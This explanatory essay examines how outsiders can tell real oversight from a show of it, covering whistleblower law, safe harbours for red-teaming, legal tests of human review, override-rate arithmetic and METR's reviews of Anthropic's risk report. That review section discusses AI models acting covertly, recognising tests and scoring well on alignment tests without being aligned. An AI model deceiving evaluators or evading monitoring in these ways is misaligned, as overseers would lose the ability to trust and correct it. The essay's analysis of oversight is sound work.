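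The ruling gave employers a reason to attack the whistleblower's character instead of addressing the report. Many people who report wrongdoing have already quarrelled with their managers, often about the problem they are reporting. Dame Janet Smith, who led the public inquiry into the murders committed by the doctor Harold Shipman, recommended dropping the good-faith requirement, and Parliament did so in 2013. Motive now affects only compensation, which a tribunal can cut by up to 25% if the worker did not act in good faith. Parliament also required workers to reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest.

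This seems right for overseers. If the tool rejects older applicants, a recruiter's report helps them just as much when it is made out of resentment. Employers need protection from malicious, made-up reports, but requiring reasonable grounds already excludes those, and the EU directive requires penalties for people who knowingly report falsehoods.

SB 53 still uses "good faith" in its rules for internal reporting, where the phrase refers to what the employee believes, not how they feel about the company. Campaigners also still use it as praise. Groups that support the American bill want protection for people who "come forward in good faith", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The phrase is harmless as a description of most whistleblowers, but making it a legal condition could lead to disputes about their motives in court again.

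### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI has not published details of the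 violations. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denies sharing its intellectual property, calls the stated reason a pretext and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she asked its IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but they did not.

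On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied leaking concerns about monitoring the company's Astra model to the news site The Information. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify limiting outside auditors' access, and wrote that current staff were "afraid to speak". OpenAI replied that it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

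Later reports added that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt used disappearing messages. Greenblatt then worked at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that took part in the investigation with METR. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert, which the three deny. Disappearing messages fit either account, since people use them both to conceal leaks and to avoid keeping sensitive material on a phone.

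The House Democrats, led by Representative Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November and a promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

SB 53 might help the researchers less than its subject suggests. METR is not an authority or a superior, so the law's main protection does not cover conversations with METR as such, even though OpenAI had brought METR in. The three would have to show that a protected disclosure, such as a warning to a manager about a catastrophic risk, contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. A court could examine the evidence on both sides, which outsiders cannot do from the company's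 statements and the researchers' posts.

The dispute matters for oversight whoever is right, because an outside evaluator depends on people inside the company to explain the logs and point out what is missing. Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. That slightly overstates this case, since Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI did, but outsiders still needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn what had happened inside its tests. If staff who deal with evaluators don't know which conversations could get them fired, the careful ones will probably say less. A company with real secrets to protect can reduce that risk by writing down beforehand what staff may share.

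### Researchers outside the company

People who do not work for the company can also find that its oversight is failing, but whistleblower laws generally do not cover them. Their usual difficulty is that testing a model for dangerous behaviour looks much like misusing it. A researcher who tries a hundred ways to get a chatbot to explain how to make a poison may break the terms of service, lose their account and face legal threats.

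In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to protect good-faith safety research in two ways. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers for such work, and under a technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts for it. They tied good faith mainly to conduct, requiring researchers to follow established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, which include avoiding harm, respecting users' privacy and reporting flaws responsibly. Because they worried that companies would favour friendly researchers, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet applicants, and that researchers should be able to appeal against a suspension.

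The model for protecting people who test AI systems came from computer security. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. It defines this as testing for flaws in a way designed to avoid harm and using the results mainly to make systems safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet does not qualify. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and a test for racial bias may not count as security research.

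Companies have adopted parts of the idea. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting software flaws, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research in January 2026, but it binds only the organisations that adopt it. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice go further, promising not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators they give access to. The promise holds only if evaluators don't deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days.

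These rules are a better test than good faith alone because evaluators can know beforehand whether they are following the rules. The main limit is that the developer still chooses which evaluators get access.

American lawmakers have done less. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption for researchers who bypass technical protections to study bias and other problems in generative AI. The office sympathised with the research but concluded that the obstacles came mostly from companies' terms of service, which copyright law could not fix. SB 53 gives outside assessors no safe harbour.

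The most useful American ruling for testing hiring tools is *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020). The academics who sued wanted to create fake profiles of jobseekers and employers to find out whether recruitment websites discriminated, but feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms. A federal court in Washington held that merely breaking those terms would not be a crime under the main federal hacking law. A researcher could test the CV-screening tool in the same way, by sending in pairs of applications that differ only in age. The vendor could still block the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

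## How can outsiders tell real oversight from a show of it?

Outsiders can use paired applications to test whether a CV-screening tool discriminates, but these don't show whether a recruiter looks at the rankings before the rejections go out. To learn that, outsiders have to establish what the recruiter was able to do, examine records of the recruiter's work, or read the employer's internal documents. European courts and regulators have some experience with this, because the legality of a decision can depend on whether a person really took part in it.

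### Legal tests of human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions include cases where the person has explicitly consented, but the organisation must then let them ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

European data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". A token gesture, such as an employer having someone click "approve", is not enough. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

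The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in the law, because the bank usually can't explain the score, and the agency, which can, wouldn't have to.

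Under the ruling, the software's influence on a decision matters more than who formally makes it. By the same reasoning, if recruiters reject almost everyone a CV tool ranks low, the vendor's ranking may count as the decision.

Dutch judges have looked more closely at the reviewers themselves. Uber deactivated several drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and in 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted its explanation that employees had reviewed the cases. An appeal court disagreed in April 2023. It found that the employees' role was not much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. A company that relies on human review therefore has to be able to prove that the review was more than symbolic.

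In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over a larger set of deactivations. According to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the case began when a human rights group complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. PPC Land (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software flagged suspected fraud or low ratings and deactivated accounts with no human involvement. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers that software was making these decisions. Uber is appealing. According to Hennis's *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (2026), the company calls the fine disproportionate and says people are now involved in such decisions.

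The UK has relaxed its general restriction on automated decisions but put the test for human involvement into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. In AI guidance that predates the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, says reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they really assessed its output, the regulator may treat the decisions as solely automated.

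California's rules on automated decision-making exempt decisions with human involvement, but a person's involvement counts only if they know how to interpret and use the system's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision.

These tests have four criteria largely in common:

- authority to reach a different result, in practice as well as on paper
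- enough knowledge to understand what the output means
- enough time to look at the individual case
- consideration of evidence other than the output.

Reviewers need enough time, since nobody can weigh other evidence in two seconds, but this requirement is more often implied than stated. Hennis, writing for a company that sells compliance training, adds that reviewers should see why the system flagged a particular person, and should depart from its proposals often enough to show that they can.

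These tests are best at identifying jobs in which nobody could have done a real review. None of them depends on whether the reviewer meant well.

### Seconds per case

Two American health insurers have faced accusations that doctors or other staff were only nominally involved in refusing to pay for care.

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PxDx at the insurer Cigna. The software compared each patient's diagnosis with the test or treatment on the bill and flagged claims where the pairing was not on a list of approved combinations. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they reportedly denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total.

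Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx uses simple sorting technology rather than AI, speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap procedures, and runs after the patient has received treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care.

This defence has some merit. If a test is never useful for a condition, a doctor can decide that once, when writing the rule, and gains little by opening each file afterwards. But that justifies the rule and doesn't make 1.2 seconds a review. The rule also fails the patients a doctor's review would help most, those with an unusual reason for the test that the diagnosis code doesn't capture.

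Cigna members sued in federal court in California. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others continue. The members' insurance plan left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge held that handing those decisions to an algorithm would conflict with the plan's wording.

The UnitedHealth case concerns a tool called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company in Minnesota. They allege that it used the tool's predictions in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for care. STAT, a health news outlet, reported that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool predicted.

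UnitedHealth says the suit has no merit. It says the tool helps staff and families plan what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions depend on the government's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrode them. The surviving two were for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth had told customers in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions, so the court could ask whether the company had done what it said. Neither this ruling nor the one on Cigna decided whether the allegations were true.

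Time per case can rule out a careful review if it is very short, but it can't prove that one happened, because a recruiter may leave a CV open without reading it. If STAT's account of the target is right, the target is more revealing than timing, since it means that staff could disagree with the tool but had a reason not to.

### Why override rates can mislead

Outsiders often ask how frequently reviewers change the system's output. That figure is easy to collect, but it means little without the system's error rate.

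Suppose a CV tool makes 10,000 recommendations in a year and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. Recruiters override 0.5% of the recommendations, or 50. Even if every override fixes a real error, they have corrected only 50 of the 500. In general, if *o* is the share of outputs that reviewers override and *p* the share that are wrong, then:

share of errors corrected ≤ *o* / *p* = 0.5% / 5% = 10%

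The true share is probably lower, because some overrides will be mistaken. If half are mistaken, the recruiters have corrected one error in twenty.

Outsiders can judge an override rate only if they know how often the tool is wrong. Suppose recruiters override 0.5% of an AI tool's recommendations. They could be catching every error if 0.4% of the recommendations are wrong, but they are missing most of them if 5% are wrong. Outsiders therefore have to estimate the error rate separately, by having qualified people recheck a random sample of cases, including those the recruiters approved. At a 5% error rate, the reviewers should find about 50 errors in a sample of 1,000, and they can count how many of those the recruiters had already fixed.

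A high override rate proves little either. A recruiter who reads nothing and reverses one recommendation in ten at random would make 1,000 changes a year, which looks conscientious. About 50 of those changes would correct errors, no more than the first group of recruiters could have corrected, and the other 950 would overturn correct recommendations. The employer would end the year with 1,400 wrong results instead of 500. Reviewers who override a system to suit their own preferences, as many professionals did in the European Commission's hiring experiment, can also have a high rate.

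Comparing how often reviewers override wrong recommendations with how often they override right ones is more useful than looking at a simple override rate. A reviewer who changes 40% of the wrong recommendations and 2% of the right ones is evidently telling them apart, while one who changes 10% of each is not. The comparison is also harder to fake than the simple rate, which an employer could raise by setting its recruiters a quota.

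Appeals have a similar weakness. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, based on the reversal of more than nine in ten appealed denials. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If those figures are right, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, and nobody would know much about the other 99,800. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate could be far below 90%. But such a high reversal rate is a warning sign, and an insurer acting in good faith would at least check a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

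### What logs can and cannot establish

Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically. An ordinary log might record that a hiring tool ranked an applicant 212th at 14:03, that a recruiter approved the ranking nine seconds later, and that the system allowed the action.

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that such a log cannot settle many of the questions that regulators and courts have to answer. For instance, a person could have intervened only if they had authority over the system at that moment and enough time to use it. The log in the example shows neither. The recruiter may have had no override button, or the rejection email may have gone out one second after the ranking.

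In Janssen's view, a record can be used to answer a question of this kind only if it classifies events in the terms the law uses, for example by marking a message as containing protected data. It must also show the relevant relation between events, such as who had authority over what and for how long, or which information came from which source.

The second feature matters most when several AI agents work together. Janssen describes a company that allows one agent to read confidential documents about a deal and another to send messages to the trading desk. The company breaks the rules only if something the first agent read ended up in a message from the second, and even a complete list of permitted actions won't show whether that happened. A tamper-evident log doesn't help, because it can show that nobody altered the record but can't add facts the record never contained.

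Janssen says the two features give "legibility, not truthfulness", because a well-designed record may still be incomplete, wrongly classified or "produced in bad faith". The argument covers only yes-or-no facts about particular events, not questions such as whether a system is fair. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions from different kinds of record, but has not yet reported results.

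The argument is nearly true by definition, since nobody can read a fact from a record that doesn't include it. In practice, an investigator can also interview the recruiter, read the employment contract and try the override button. Better logs would matter most where those alternatives are weakest, as when an agent took four hundred actions overnight while nobody was watching. Even a perfect record of the recruiter's authority and available time would show only that the recruiter could have intervened, not whether they thought about the applicant.

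The organisation that needs the evidence often doesn't have it. Piernot explains in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that an AI-assisted decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources and software belonging to different companies. A company that connects an outside AI service to its own systems often logs the inputs and outputs, but may not log the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved, or the thresholds that turned a score into a rejection. If an applicant complains in October about a decision made in April, the employer may be unable to tell which configuration produced it.

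An employer can reduce this problem by requiring the vendor to keep version records and share them on request. But as Hennis points out, a vendor's compliance documents are evidence about the tool. They can't show whether anyone at the employer looked at its output before rejecting someone.

### The "humanwashing" critique

Companies benefit from overstating how much their reviewers do. Customers find human review reassuring, and it can exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions in the GDPR or California law. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses its title, modelled on "greenwashing", to describe language that makes a system look as good as possible by mentioning a human without explaining what the human does.

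Wilson and colleagues mainly criticize the phrase "human in the loop". It makes sense for a remotely operated machine, where an operator receives information from the sensors and sends instructions back to the motors. It also fits some kinds of training, in which people's corrections improve a model over time. But when a recruiter approves a ranking and an applicant is rejected, the recruiter usually gets no information about whether the rejection was right. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase suggests an operator's kind of control in settings where the person may only be receiving information.

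They also blame the way laws define automation. The EU's abandoned AI Liability Directive would have excluded systems in which a person played a role, so companies had a reason to mention a person's involvement without describing it.

Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human overseer is supposed to have on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of that effect. They conclude that if the overseer has no evident effect, the claim of oversight is probably humanwashing.

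How often an overseer intervenes is a good first question, but a lack of interventions doesn't show that oversight is fake when the job is to stop rare disasters. A person who watches a well-built system for two years may never need to intervene, and their record will look the same as that of someone who paid no attention. A test with planted errors can tell them apart. Outsiders can reasonably ask for the results, and a company that advertises human oversight but has never run such a test has little basis for the claim.

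"Washing" also suggests an intention to mislead. An employer may publicly claim that its recruiters catch most mistakes, and sincerely believe it, without ever having measured their work. That is careless but not yet dishonest. If the employer then learns that they miss nine errors in ten and leaves the claim on its website, its honesty is much harder to defend.

### METR's first look at Anthropic's risk report

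Frontier developers also make claims about their own oversight, and outsiders have far more trouble checking those claims. The "trust but verify" approach behind California's SB 53 depends on someone being able to verify them. One of the fullest attempts so far is the work on Anthropic by METR, the evaluator that OpenAI also brought in after the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers catastrophic risks from its models, includes a long argument about misalignment. The company claimed that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would probably cause little harm, and that severe misalignment it had failed to notice was very unlikely. It also acknowledged that the models might be better at acting covertly, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed.

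METR published its review of that argument on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight". They based it only on the internal version of the report and did not inspect Anthropic's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

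METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July was low. But it reached that view mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and put less weight on the company's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

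For a duty of oversight, METR's reasons for agreeing matter more than the agreement itself. A hospital ward may have few infections because the nurses wash their hands or because the patients are healthy, and an inspector who credits the patients' health has not endorsed the ward's hygiene. The main reason for METR's reassurance is that Anthropic's models have limited capabilities. That reason will weaken as the models become more capable, and the company will have to rely more on its safeguards.

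### Closer access and more redactions

On 15 October, five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced much broader access for METR. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers could now use internal systems much as employees do. Under the new terms, Anthropic could not veto METR's risk analysis, though it could still remove confidential information.

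METR used its closer access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

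METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

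Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as commercial interests, since details of how to speed up research would also help less careful developers. But outsiders can't judge whether each redaction was necessary without seeing the redacted material. A second reviewer with the same access as METR, perhaps from a government body, could at least check whether METR's conclusions follow from the hidden evidence.

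The access did reveal a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

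The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for research that AI has accelerated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published on 5 November with the larger assessment. It agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

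Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore did not concede that its August report had been wrong.

### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't take away, and too many personal connections with the industry. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*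 (2026), a pilot study of four developers, also acknowledges that METR's need for good relations with companies had influenced how it worked and what it published.

Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority, since METR is at Anthropic by invitation and a bank can't ask its regulator to leave. The charge that METR's work is therefore worthless is less convincing, because a reviewer with no power to stop a release can still make it harder for a company to say something untrue. METR publicly criticised a company that could have vetoed its October review, and it has found specific mistakes. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one.

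Even a perfectly independent reviewer would have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A company can report good results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "auditing" AI companies is premature because they don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. An accountant can compare a balance sheet with bank statements and accepted rules, whereas METR has to judge an argument about unfamiliar systems. Two competent reviewers might reach different conclusions from the same evidence.

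### Evidence of effort and evidence of intent

Good faith requires both honesty and real effort, and effort is easier for an outsider to examine. A reviewer can count the people who monitor a system, check whether they had time for the cases they approved, and find out what happened after each alarm. These checks don't require agreement about how dangerous the system is. METR could doubt that Anthropic's methods would detect a serious problem, but an inspector with much less expertise could check whether anyone had read a given day's alerts. Basic checks like these would have been useful at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

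An employer might spend thousands of hours on reviews that catch nothing, so outsiders need to look at how many planted errors reviewers catch, or how many mistakes they missed that turn up in random rechecks, as well as at hours and staff.

Intent is harder to judge because nobody can observe it directly. Courts infer it from what people knew and what they then did, and they can order companies to hand over emails and make witnesses answer questions under oath. In a voluntary review, the reviewer sees only what the company agrees to show. When METR finds nothing dishonest, that is some evidence of honesty, but weaker evidence than the same finding from a search that Anthropic could not limit.

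Comparing private and public statements is one of the few tests of honesty available to a reviewer without legal powers. The public version of Anthropic's August report left out how close the company's central estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company felt. Both would have mattered to a reader, and nobody outside the company could have noticed the omission without access to the private version. The omission doesn't prove bad faith, because the public statement matched the central estimate, which Anthropic thought was probably too high.

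An outsider can also return later to see what an organisation did with bad news. Suppose an employer learns from a random recheck in March that its recruiters, who review 200 CVs an afternoon, miss nine in ten of the tool's errors. The employer may honestly not have known until then. But if an inspector returns in September and finds the same recruiters still reviewing 200 CVs an afternoon, the employer can no longer say it didn't know.
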